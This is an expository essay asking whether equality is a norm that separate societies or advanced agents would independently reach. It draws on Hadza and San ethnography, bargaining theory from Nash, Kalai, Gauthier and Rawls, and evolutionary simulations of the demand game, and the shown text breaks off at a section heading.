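# Egalitarianism as a convergent norm of cooperation, and whether advanced agents would arrive at it

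## What is being claimed when equality is called a rediscoverable norm?

Egalitarianism is the view that people are equal in some respect that matters, and that the way they live together ought to reflect it. Philosophers usually treat it as a moral or political position, which a society may hold or reject. Some writers make a different claim, that equality is one of the norms so general and so useful for living together that any society of reasoning agents would eventually reinvent them, roughly as separate peoples reinvented farming. Calling equality rediscoverable means claiming that it is a convergent norm, one that agents or societies with separate origins tend to reach without copying it from one another. On this view, it would arise among peoples who never met, among any intelligent species elsewhere, and among artificial agents that had to deal with one another.

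One commenter on an online forum argued that members of an intelligent species either evolve together or become clever enough to copy each other, even as adversaries. Their interactions therefore come to resemble those in evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread through a population. Repeated games among social animals then tend to produce cooperation and possibly altruism. An agent that also understands how it came to exist, and how arbitrary the process that shaped its preferences was, has less reason to treat those preferences as special. The commenter expected this to favour egalitarianism on aesthetic as well as practical grounds. The argument is a rough sketch from intuition, as the commenter acknowledged. In another discussion on the same forum, a different commenter started from similar ideas and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. This commenter argued that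 human values grew out of one particular set of repeated games and limits on computation, along with many accidents of religion and philosophy, and that not all past cultures came to value equality in the way people today seem to.

History supports the second commenter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), the concept of equal moral worth as such did not exist for much of history, while the belief that some humans are inferior by nature was everywhere. The claim could still be true, since agents can converge on a norm late and with exceptions. But a claim that allows for delays and exceptions is hard to test until somebody specifies which kind of equality it concerns and how agents are supposed to reach it.

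### Equal shares, equal standing and levelling

Researchers use the word "egalitarianism" loosely. Even within psychology, *Exploring Egalitarianism*, a review of how the field defines and measures the idea, found no framework that unites its uses. Three of these uses need to be distinguished to address the question of convergence.

Equal shares is the norm that a jointly available good should be divided equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political philosophers who defend a version of this norm disagree about whether the good is resources, opportunities, welfare or capabilities. The disagreement matters because equality in one good tends to produce inequality in another. For example, if two people get identical plates of food and one is twice the other's size, the larger person is less well fed.

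Equal standing is the norm that each member's interests and claims count the same. It includes what philosophers call basic equality, the idea that all humans have the same moral worth, and it underlies the relational ideal of a community without superiors and inferiors. Equal standing does not determine how to divide anything. For example, Marx wanted each person to contribute according to ability and receive according to need, so people would receive unequal amounts even though everyone's needs were taken seriously.

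Levelling is collective action by members of a group to stop anyone from dominating the rest. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm 1993) describes egalitarian behaviour as the domination of leaders by their own followers. Ridicule is a common method. *Egalitarianism* (Laws 2022) mentions "insulting the meat", in which people belittle a kill so that the hunter cannot gain prestige from it. Levelling does not require anyone to value equality. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss 2017) simulates individuals who want only to dominate and resent being dominated. Once these individuals could gossip, they formed coalitions that brought down whoever was dominant.

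The Hadza, foragers of northern Tanzania, show that one society can be egalitarian in some of these ways and not in others. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) compares ethnographic accounts of the Hadza with those of three other African forager groups, the Mbuti, the San and the Okiek. The Hadza have no chief with authority over the others, and although a camp may be named after an elder, this gives him no particular role or influence. Big game is shared with the whole camp, but only initiated men may eat the most sacred and nutritious cuts. So levelling is strong, sharing is broad but not equal, and a woman's claim to the best meat counts for less than a man's.

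The sharing also does not prove that the Hadza want equal outcomes as such. In an economic experiment reported in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025), Hadza participants were averse to inequality mainly when they were the ones with less. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) finds that societies with an egalitarian reputation are often unequal in seven domains, including leadership, gender, land and reproduction. It proposes to redefine egalitarian societies as those where most individuals secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. If this is right, the forager record is much better evidence that societies converge on levelling than that they converge on equal shares or equal standing.

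Equal shares, equal standing and levelling also occur separately in other cases. A prison can give every inmate the same ration without any levelling and without giving inmates equal standing with the guards. A hospital that treats the sickest patient first gives its patients equal standing but very unequal amounts of care.

The principle that like cases should be treated alike is weaker than any of these, though easily mistaken for them. Plato and Aristotle both held it. It is probably the best candidate for a convergent norm, since it is hard to see how a group could have general rules without something like it. But it requires equal treatment only for those who are already equal in the relevant way, and for most of its history people found it compatible with slavery. Much therefore depends on who counts as a member. Rousseau argued in 1755 that social inequalities came from convention,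 not nature, but he exempted the inequality of women, and Mary Wollstonecraft criticized him for it. Even if every society arrives at some circle of equals, that doesn't establish how wide the circle will be.

### Four ways to arrive at the same norm

Separate societies might come to the same norm by four routes, each of which would leave different traces. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) describes moral psychology as the joint product of biological evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning, which work on different timescales. This section counts biological evolution as one route and groups the other two as a second, learning. Agents that can think about principles or negotiate with one another could also reach the norm by reasoning or explicit bargaining.

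A disposition spreads by selection when individuals who have it leave more descendants. One would expect such a disposition to appear early in life, before much teaching, and in every human population. There is some evidence of this for inequity aversion, a preference against unequal material outcomes. *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, a study of children's behaviour in a bargaining game, cites earlier work in which four-month-old infants already expected an equal distribution. However, infants could expect equality without preferring it. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, describe mixed results across the many other species tested. Chimpanzees at first seemed to show inequity aversion, but later studies could explain their behaviour as social disappointment instead. O'Connor cautions that evolutionary models in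 general show which behaviour is advantageous, but are compatible with any psychological mechanism that produces it.

Learning includes individual trial and error and imitating what has worked for others in the group. Learned behaviour is similar within groups, varies between them, and changes when circumstances change. Thomson and colleagues report such a change among San who settled in one place. Centralised leadership and differences in wealth appeared as people came to rely on stored food and could no longer walk away from a quarrel or a bully. A norm that disappears within a few generations of settling down is unlikely to be a fixed instinct. It looks more like a response to conditions, and other societies might reach it again under the same conditions and lose it without them.

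Philosophers have mostly had the reasoning route in mind, in which an agent arrives at the norm because an argument leads there. The argument has to be short and general enough for very different minds to find it. If this route is real, we should see similar arguments in traditions that had no contact, ideally including some where the conclusion didn't benefit the people who drew it. The absence of the idea of equal moral worth from so much of the historical record counts against this route. If the argument is short, its proponents need to explain why so many capable people missed it. One explanation is self-interest, since people with the leisure to write philosophy often had slaves or servants. That may well be true, but it would mean that reasoning also needs favourable circumstances to lead to the norm.

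In explicit bargaining, the parties make proposals and settle on terms. Bargaining can be recognized by how the terms depend on each party's disagreement point, which is what it gets if no agreement is reached. A party that can do well alone can hold out for more. Equal terms that came from bargaining should therefore shift when the balance of power shifts, whereas a norm that came from argument should hold, at least among those the argument convinced.

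Real cases mix the routes. Boehm notes that egalitarian behaviour occurs in many social and ecological settings, and takes this as a sign that members shape such societies deliberately. That puts his foragers somewhere between learning and bargaining. They have an ethos against bossiness that they can state and defend.

On any route, a norm that is inherited or copied has not been rediscovered. If two peoples share a norm because both descend from a people that had it, or because one took it from the other, the norm arose only once. Anthropologists know this as Galton's problem. Societies that look like independent data points may be copies of one another, and counting them separately then overstates the evidence. Thomson and colleagues chose their four groups partly because they have no likely recent common ancestor, though this does not rule out ideas spreading between neighbours. The same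 difficulty arises for written philosophy. Laws reports Graeber and Wengrow's thesis that the egalitarian thinking behind the French Revolution followed from discussions with indigenous theorists such as Kondiaronk, a chief of the Huron in North America. If they are right, Huron and French egalitarianism count as one discovery. Likewise, a trait that humans share with bonobos might go back to a single ancestor, and a machine that learned from human writing to call equality fair has not rediscovered the norm.

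Copying undermines the count only when it happens between the societies being counted, because imitation within a society is how a learned norm spreads there.

### Recognising a norm, endorsing it and adhering to it

Even if two societies arrived at a norm of equality separately, "arriving" could mean several things. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, an essay about which moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would give if all of them were trying to give the same one, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch distinguishes between recognising, endorsing and adhering to a norm. In his usage, to recognise a norm is to see that it is the answer such a population would settle on. To endorse it is to tell others, or one's own members, that it is good. To adhere to it is to act on it.

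Critch uses an imaginary case to separate endorsing a norm from adhering to it. About 1% of the population adheres somewhat to the norm that some behaviour X is good, and gains a little by it. About 99% has no norm on the subject, and practically nobody holds that X is bad. Critch suggests that if people can fairly easily work out that "X is good" is the more adaptive of the two norms, that may be enough to make it the answer everybody would name, although hardly anybody lives by it. Endorsement without adherence is more familiar, and Critch calls it hypocrisy. The United States, for example, kept slaves after stating in its Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal. People can also adhere to a norm without much endorsing it. A Hadza or San hunter who gives away his meat because his neighbours would otherwise shame him has kept the norm, whatever he thinks of it.

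Even if clever beings would all recognise equality as the obvious answer, we could infer very little from that about how they would behave. A being could pass an examination on fairness and still take the larger share. Evidence about conduct, meanwhile, often leaves motives open. Anyone who says that advanced agents would "arrive at" equality needs to specify whether they mean that agents would recognise the norm or adhere to it. Adherence matters more for most practical purposes.

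### The games, and why rationality does not pick the equal split

Most formal work on the question uses a few simple games. A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Equilibria matter because behaviour tends to stay at one once it gets there. The payoffs below are O'Connor's, with the row player's payoff first.

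In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does: 3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Players choose how much to contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and shared among all of them. As long as each unit contributed returns less than one unit to its contributor, the equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

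These games are about cooperation and have little to do with equality. The bad outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 1, is as equal as the good one. A society could solve every problem of this type and still have to decide who gets what.

The ultimatum game deals with division directly. One player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Say that there are 10 units, and that the players care only about their own payoff. A responder who is offered 1 does better to take it than to refuse, so a proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 9. Strictly speaking there are other equilibria. If the responder's strategy is to refuse anything below 5, the proposer can do no better than to offer 5, and neither gains by changing alone. That equilibrium rests on a threat, though, and a self-interested responder who actually faced an offer of 1 would have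 no reason to carry it out. (People in experiments do often refuse low offers, to a degree that varies between cultures.)

The lopsided result may be due to the rules, which let one player move first and control the resource. The Nash demand game removes that advantage. In this version, two players divide a resource of size 10, and each demands 3, 5 or 7 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total 10 or less, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, both get the disagreement payoff, which is 0.

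| | Demand 3 | Demand 5 | Demand 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Demand 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Demand 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The cell where both players demand 5 is an equilibrium, because a player who drops to 3 gets 3 instead of 5, and one who goes up to 7 gets nothing. The cell where one demands 3 and the other 7 is also an equilibrium, as is its mirror image. The player with 3 may resent it, but raising the demand to 5 brings the total to 12 and leaves both with nothing, while the player with 7 would get less by demanding less. In every other cell, at least one player gains by changing. For example, if both demand 3, 4 units go unclaimed and either could get more by demanding more, and if both demand 7, either would do better to drop to 3.

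The game thus has three pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each player makes one demand for certain, and only one of them is equal. If the players may demand any whole number from 1 to 9, there are nine pure equilibria, one for each pair of demands that adds up to 10, and still only one is equal. Letting the players randomise does not favour the even split either. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, there is an equilibrium in which each player demands 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7. Both players then have the same prospects, but each gets only 3 on average, because about a third of the time both demand 7 and get nothing.

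Even if both players know the whole table, know that the other knows it, and reason without error, nothing in their own self-interest singles out 5 and 5. A player who is sure of facing a demand of 7 is rational to ask for 3. Anyone who thinks that rational agents would settle on equality has to add something to rationality, such as a principle of fair agreement, a shared sense of which answer stands out, or a history of past play. O'Connor notes that in evolutionary models of this game, the equal demand is more likely to take over a population than the unequal ones. Part of the reason is that "Demand 5" works when everybody follows it, whereas a society where some demand 3 and others demand 7 needs a way to determine who asks for which.

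## Can reasoning about a fair bargain lead any agent to equality?

An argument from symmetry might favor an equal split in the demand game where self-interest does not. Suppose that A and B have ten units to divide and that nothing relevant distinguishes them. They want the units equally, did the same amount of work for them and would be equally badly off without a deal. If A gives a reason for having 7, B can give the same reason for having 7. They cannot both have 7, so the reason cannot justify either claim, and the same is true of any other unequal split. This is probably the best candidate for a short argument that very different minds could all find, because it uses no facts about human psychology and requires only that an agent can consider the matter from the other side.

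The argument has gaps, though. An unequal split can last without a justification, since 7 and 3 is an equilibrium of the demand game. Symmetry alone also doesn't imply equal shares, because throwing away all ten units or tossing a coin for them would treat A and B alike too. A rule against waste excludes throwing the units away, but not the coin toss, which gives both the same chance even though one of them ends up with everything. Most seriously, real parties always differ in something, such as their needs, tastes or alternatives, and symmetry does not determine which differences should count. Formal theories of bargaining try to extend the argument to parties who differ.

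### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash gave the best-known extension. He asked how much two highly rational people should each expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He measured gains in utility, a number that represents a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. For example, someone who is indifferent between a sure thing and an even chance of a prize or nothing gives the sure thing half the prize's utility. Nash set both people's utilities to zero at the disagreement point. The unit of each person's scale is still arbitrary, so doubling all of one person's numbers should not change what the two agree on.

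He then imposed three conditions. Under efficiency, the parties never settle on one outcome when another would make both better off. Under symmetry, if the set of possible outcomes looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility. Under independence, if some options disappear but the outcome the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these requirements is to choose the outcome where the product of the two parties' utility gains is largest.

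Nash's proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because a lottery that mixed a little of it with (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where the utilities sum to 2. If the whole square were available, (1, 1) would be the solution by efficiency and symmetry. Removing the unavailable outcomes from the square leaves (1, 1) in place, so by independence it is also the solution to the original problem. In effect, Nash solves an imaginary bargain between indistinguishable parties and applies the result to parties who differ.

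In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without using money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on the utility scales Nash chose, but this doesn't mean Bill did better, because the scales have no common unit. If Bill and Jack could also pay each other in money, and the utility of money were linear for both, Nash's rule would give them equal money profits. That is close to equal shares, although they would share only the gain from the deal equally, not everything they own.

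### Equal gains and equal concessions

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied a rule that compares two parties' gains in utility and selects the best outcome at which those gains are equal. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, illustrate it with a used car. If the seller won't take less than $10,000 and the buyer won't pay more than $11,000, the equal-gains price is $10,500. One attraction of the rule is that both parties benefit when there is more to divide, which Nash's rule does not guarantee. Shea and Yu built an AI negotiator to aim at equal gains, partly because earlier research had found that fairness matters in how humans bargain. They chose that aim, so the negotiator did not rediscover the norm itself.

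The philosopher David Gauthier had the more ambitious aim of showing that agents who care only about satisfying their own preferences would have reason to accept a moral constraint. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) starts with factories that discharge their waste into the air and so end up in a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Many different agreements would leave every factory better off.

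To choose among these, Gauthier gives each party a range, from what it would get without agreement up to the most it could get while the others came out barely ahead. A party's concession is the fraction of this range that it gives up. Every possible agreement has some largest concession. Under Gauthier's principle of minimax concession, rational parties choose the agreement where the largest concession is as small as possible. He argues that somebody has to concede at least that much if there is to be any agreement. If conceding that much were irrational for one party, it would be irrational for all, because the same policy is rational for everyone, and they would lose an agreement that it is rational to make. Nobody has reason to concede more than necessary, either.

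The symmetry comes from the premise that the same policy is rational for everyone, but that policy need not require equal fractions. Everyone could also follow the policy "Concede less if you can wait longer", which would favour more patient parties.

Gauthier also has to explain why anyone would keep the agreement. Hume worried about a "sensible knave" who generally keeps agreements but breaks them whenever he would gain by it. Gauthier replies that a bargain is only worth making if the parties can expect one another to keep it, so if making it is rational, keeping it is too. This reply seems insufficient, because the knave already benefits from being expected to comply and gains more by cheating unseen. Gauthier accepts that his conclusion requires modifying the usual conception of rationality as maximising, and argues that adopting the modified version would itself be rational.

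### Five ways to divide ten units

An example shows how far these rules diverge. A and B divide ten units, and both get 0 if they don't agree. A's utility from x units is x, so every unit is worth the same to A. B's utility from the remaining 10 − x units is √(10 − x), so each additional unit is worth less to B than the one before.

Nash's rule maximises x√(10 − x), which requires 2(10 − x) = x and gives A 6.67 units. Equal gains requires x = √(10 − x), or x² + x − 10 = 0, which gives A 2.70. The utilitarian rule maximises x + √(10 − x). Once B has a quarter of a unit, anything further is worth more to A than to B, so A gets 9.75. Under Gauthier's principle, both parties get the same fraction of their best possible result, so x/10 = √(10 − x)/√10 and A gets 6.18. Equal division ignores utilities and gives each of them 5.

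| Rule | Units to A | Units to B | A's utility | B's utility | Compares utilities between persons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's product | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 1.83 | No |
| Equal gains | 2.70 | 7.30 | 2.70 | 2.70 | Yes |
| Utilitarian sum | 9.75 | 0.25 | 9.75 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Gauthier's concessions | 6.18 | 3.82 | 6.18 | 1.95 | No |
| Equal division | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | No |

All five rules treat the parties symmetrically. If A and B exchanged tastes, they would exchange shares too. But under different rules, A's share ranges from about a quarter of the total to nearly all of it. So agents could all accept symmetry and still disagree about whether to equalise units, utility gains or proportional concessions, or just to count everyone's utility equally in a sum.

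B's low share under Nash's rule can be interpreted as a result of B's caution. With a square-root utility, B would accept 2.5 units for certain in place of an even chance of all ten, whereas A would accept no less than 5. Someone who is more afraid of coming away with nothing settles for less. Many people would think it unfair for B to get half as much as A merely for being more cautious.

The last column of the table matters a great deal for agents who are unlike each other. Doubling every number on B's scale doesn't change B's preferences or choices, or the results under Nash's rule and Gauthier's principle. But A's share rises from 2.70 to 4.63 under equal gains and falls from 9.75 to 9 under the utilitarian sum. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a split at the core of bargaining theory between two views of utility.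 On one view, utilities represent only a person's own preferences, and on the other they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. A group can use equal gains or the utilitarian sum only if its members agree on a common unit. Humans can often guess how much something matters to another human, but agents built very differently would have less evidence for such guesses.

Rachmilevitch (2023) shows in *The Nash bargaining solution* that when two people divide a resource, Nash's share always falls between the equal-gains and utilitarian shares, as 6.67 does here, but that this can fail with three people. Other symmetric rules give different answers. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) defends a rule that rescales each person's utility to run from zero to one before adding the results, which would give A 7.5 units.

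The economist Barry Nalebuff points out that Nash's axioms lead to different results depending on whether the parties think of gains relative to no agreement or of sacrifices relative to their ideal outcome. Nalebuff (2019) asks which rules give the same result under both descriptions. In the example, this requirement leaves A with between 6.18 and 7.5 units. Adding a modified symmetry axiom gives A 7.5 units, while adding an axiom of reciprocity instead gives A 6.18.

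### Does rationality require symmetry?

A defender of convergence could accept all this and still insist that rational parties who really are alike must gain equally. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* traces the dispute over this claim to the economists John Harsanyi and Thomas Schelling, who took opposing views of Nash's symmetry axiom. Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint and not an implication of rationality, so relying on it undermines any attempt to derive justice from rationality alone. Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract*, disagrees and offers a derivation of symmetry that uses no moral assumptions.

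Nash's explanation of the symmetry axiom supports its critics. He wrote that it "expresses equality of bargaining skill", which only some pairs of bargainers have. If we drop symmetry and keep his other requirements, we can also maximise products that give one party's gain extra weight. With ten units to divide, linear utilities and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the parties get 7 and 3 without either making a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996), giving up symmetry probably means giving up a unique solution.

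Models that describe the process of bargaining support a similar conclusion. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns making offers, and in certain cases they reach the same result as Nash's axioms. But the split depends on how much each party loses by waiting, and the more patient party gets more. The two get equal terms if they are equally patient and the delays between offers are very short.

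Even if Thoma is right, her result would only help parties who are alike in the respects that the bargaining problem represents. She would have shown that it is irrational to favour A for no reason, but not that B's caution, or A's ability to manage alone, is a bad reason to favour A.

### Starting from unequal positions

Suppose A and B have linear utilities, so each values every unit equally, and A can now secure 4 units without B. B still gets nothing without a deal. Nash's rule maximises (x − 4)(10 − x), where x is A's share, which gives 7 to A and 3 to B. Equal gains and Gauthier's principle lead to the same split. A keeps the 4 units it could get alone, and the two divide the remaining 6 equally. In general, if A can secure d units alone, it ends up with 5 + d/2. The utilitarian sum cannot select a division, because every division adds up to 10.

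The power to hurt the other party has the same effect. Suppose that A can secure nothing alone but can make B lose 4 units if they don't agree. Nash's product is then x(14 − x), and A again gets 7. Nash's 1950 paper excludes such cases by assuming that neither party can affect the other without consent, but the parties' rationality doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds. The philosopher John Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice on these grounds, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

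So bargaining reproduces prior advantage. The theory takes the disagreement point as given, whether A's 4 units come from hard work, luck or theft.

Gauthier illustrated how bad this could get with a planet that has two inhabited islands. The Purple People have built an ideally just society on one island, while the Green People on the other have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. Only the Purples can cross the ocean, and they could kill all the Greens without risking serious retaliation. Some Purples want to give up their comfortable lives to rescue the Greens. Some propose mutually beneficial exchange that starts from what each people now has, and others want no contact. The last group, the Hobbists, argue that the right baseline is what would happen without an agreement. Without one, the Purples would do best to eliminate the Greens and take their island, so they have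 no reason to bargain.

Gauthier thinks this would be wrong, but he admits that he can't show it using minimax concession. He needs a further constraint on the baseline, similar to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "Lockean proviso". Roughly, it would forbid improving your own position by worsening someone else's. Gauthier does not claim to have derived this constraint from rational choice. It also would not be enough to restore equal shares. In the ten-unit example, it would stop A from profiting by a threat to harm B, but A could still secure 4 units alone and so would end up with 7.

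*Justice as Optimific Bargaining* instead proposes choosing the disagreement points by a moral rule that combines Kantian and utilitarian ideas. The parties then start with equal bargaining power, but this equality again comes from a moral rule about the starting point.

### The veil of ignorance

A more radical remedy is to ask what the parties would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know which of them they are. Nobody can then hold out for terms that favour A, because anyone might turn out to be B. The veil also removes bargaining. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls's parties all reason in the same way from the same information, so the problem reduces to one individual's choice.

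The veil still does not determine a single answer. Harsanyi's version, set out in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gives the chooser an equal chance of being anyone in the society. According to a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a rational chooser in that position must rank arrangements by average utility. When the number of people is fixed, the arrangement with the highest average utility also has the highest total. In the first ten-unit example, where B's utility was the square root of B's units, Harsanyi's chooser would therefore give A 9.75 units and B 0.25.

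Rawls denied that the parties have any basis for assigning such probabilities. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties, and would then allow only those economic inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Rawls meant this for the main institutions of a society, but we can apply the second idea to the example. If we measure how well off people are by their utility, the worse-off party does best when each party gets a utility of 2.70, which is the equal-gains result. Rawls instead used primary goods, which are things like income and opportunities that people want whatever their other aims. If the ten units count as primary goods, the worse-off party does best with a split of 5 and 5, as long as the total is fixed. If an unequal arrangement produced 8 for one party and 6 for the other, Rawls's chooser would prefer it to 5 and 5.

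The veil removes prior advantage more effectively. Suppose both utilities are linear and one party can secure 4 units alone. Rawls's chooser does not know which party that is, and picks 5 units for each. Harsanyi's chooser is indifferent, since the average is 5 however the units are divided. Harsanyi's reasoning leads to an equal split if the value of each additional unit declines at the same rate for both parties, because equal shares then give the highest average utility.

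However, A knows that it can secure 4 alone. It gets 7 by bargaining and 5 by reasoning behind the veil. Asking A to disregard its position means asking it to give up 2 units, possibly without getting anything it values in return. The veil excludes a fact that is true and relevant to A's interests, so it does not correct an error in A's reasoning. A could agree that it would choose 5 and 5 in ignorance and still bargain for 7, recognising the norm without adhering to it.

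Sometimes agents really don't know what position they will end up in. The economist James Buchanan put the parties to his social contract behind this thinner "veil of uncertainty". If A doubts that its advantage will last, it has a selfish reason to prefer rules that would also protect it in B's position. The strength of this reason depends on how much A can foresee and how long the rules will last. The reason would be weak for an agent that could predict its own prospects accurately.

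Contractualists can reply that they aren't trying to persuade a self-interested agent to be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes contractarians such as Gauthier, who try to derive morality from non-moral reasons, from contractualists such as Rawls, who give the parties moral commitments from the start. Contractualists ask which terms are acceptable to people who already regard one another as free and equal, and they use the veil to keep irrelevant advantages from affecting the answer. Rawls held that the conditions he imposed are "ones that we do in fact accept". If we accept them, A's insistence on its 4 units doesn't refute the argument, because A is only declining to offer terms that it could justify to B.

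This also answers the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that an agreement nobody made can't bind anyone. On the contractualist view, the hypothetical agreement shows us what reasons we already have, and does not create an obligation the way a promise does.

The reply works well for people who have those commitments. Most humans seem to have them to some degree, and it would be odd to design a moral theory for humans that assumed they had none. But as an argument for convergence, it assumes the equal standing it would need to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarianism, Rawls based equal standing on the capacities for a conception of the good and for a sense of justice. He thought that every human group has both. An agent could reason excellently and still lack the capacity for a sense of justice, and the veil argument would not give it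 one.

The economist Ken Binmore looked for a middle way. He tried to defend something like Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for agents constrained only by rational self-interest. He drops some of Rawls's assumptions and, in later work, relies on biological evolution to set the conditions in which people bargain. If he succeeds, agents with the right evolutionary history would arrive at roughly equal terms without a prior commitment to fairness. But the explanation would then depend on that history, and agents without it could reason just as well and settle on different terms.

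## Does equal division evolve among agents who are not trying to be fair?

Binmore's proposal raises the question of what evolution does to agents who start with no commitment to fairness. The simplest models use players far less capable than Nash's or Gauthier's bargainers. Each player makes the same demand every time, without thinking about what the other party will do, and only the proportion of players making each demand changes. If equal division spreads in such a population, it can't be because anyone values equality or has followed an argument for it.

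### Replicator dynamics in the demand game

The usual model of change is replicator dynamics, in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. For example, the members of a very large population might meet at random in pairs and play the demand game with demands of 3, 5 and 7. In each generation, we multiply each demand's share of the population by its average payoff divided by the population's average payoff. Biologists devised the model for asexual reproduction, with payoffs standing for offspring. Alexander and Skyrms (1999) point out in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that it also describes a culture in which people imitate strategies in proportion to their success.

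Let x₃, x₅ and x₇ be the shares of the population that demand 3, 5 and 7. A demand of 3 always succeeds, so it earns 3. A demand of 5 fails only against a demand of 7, so it earns 5(1 − x₇) on average. A demand of 7 succeeds only against a demand of 3, so it earns 7x₃ on average.

Suppose a third of the population makes each demand. Demands of 3, 5 and 7 then earn 3, 3.33 and 2.33 on average, and the population average is 2.89. After one generation the shares are 35%, 38% and 27%, and after two they are 34%, 45% and 21%. As demands of 7 become rarer, demands of 5 succeed more often, and eventually everybody demands 5.

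Suppose instead that 50% of agents start out demanding 3, 10% demanding 5 and 40% demanding 7. Their payoffs are 3, 3 and 3.5, with an average of 3.2. The payoff from demanding 5 is below average, and the share of agents who demand it keeps shrinking until only demands of 3 and 7 are left.

These two outcomes are the stable states of the model. When everybody demands 5, the average payoff is 5. This is an equilibrium of the game, so any other demand earns less and cannot spread. In the other stable state, some players demand 3 and the rest demand 7. Both demands must earn the same for the shares to stay constant, which requires 7x₃ = 3, where x₃ is the share of players who demand 3. So 3/7 demand 3 and 4/7 demand 7, and everybody earns 3 on average. If demands of 7 became more common than this, they would meet demands of 3 less often and earn less than 3, so their share would fall back.

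A single newcomer who demands 5 cannot invade this mixture. The newcomer earns 5 from the 3/7 of the population who demand 3 and nothing from the others, for an average of 15/7, or about 2.14. Existing players average 3, so the newcomer's strategy dies out, although everyone would earn more if they all adopted it. A large enough group of newcomers would succeed. If they replace players who demand 7 and make up a share s of the population, each earns an average of 5(3/7 + s), which is more than 3 once s exceeds 6/35, so about one player in six would have to change at roughly the same time.

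### How often populations reach equal division

The state a population ends in depends on where it starts. The set of starting states that lead to a given stable state is called its basin of attraction. Simulations can estimate each basin's size by starting from many random points. The philosopher Brian Skyrms did this for the demand game in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) and found that equal division had the largest basin. Alexander and Skyrms later ran the model 100,000 times for players dividing ten dimes.

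| Final state | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Everybody demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Mixture of 4 and 6 | 27,469 |
| Mixture of 3 and 7 | 8,801 |
| Mixture of 2 and 8 | 1,483 |
| Mixture of 1 and 9 | 38 |

Dividing the money into larger or smaller units changed the figure for equal division only slightly, to between 57% and 63%. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (1999), a technical report by Alexander, also gives about 62%. Most of the other runs ended close to equality. Nearly three-quarters of them reached the mixture of 4 and 6. When the players divided a hundred pennies, the most common unequal outcome was a mixture of 49 and 51.

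The 62% figure is the proportion of possible starting points that lead to equal division, with each counted as equally likely. It is not the probability that a real society would come to divide things equally, because a population descended from groups with a steep hierarchy might well start from a point that does not lead there.

Occasional mistakes could still move such a population to equal division. The economist Peyton Young studied what happens if players sometimes pick a strategy at random, as an experiment or by accident. Eventually, enough players will do this at the same time to push the population out of any stable state, but leaving equal division takes much longer on average than leaving an unequal mixture. Young proved that as these random choices become rarer, the proportion of time the population spends at equal division approaches one.

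The population might take a very long time to reach equal division. Alexander and Skyrms consider 10,000 players in the mixture of 4 and 6, where about 3,333 demand 6. To tip the population towards equal division, 1,334 of these would have to try demanding 5 in the same generation. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, we would expect about 33 to try it. Young's theorem therefore identifies the outcome favoured over an unlimited time, but this may have little bearing on what a large population does in its first few thousand generations.

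### Who meets whom

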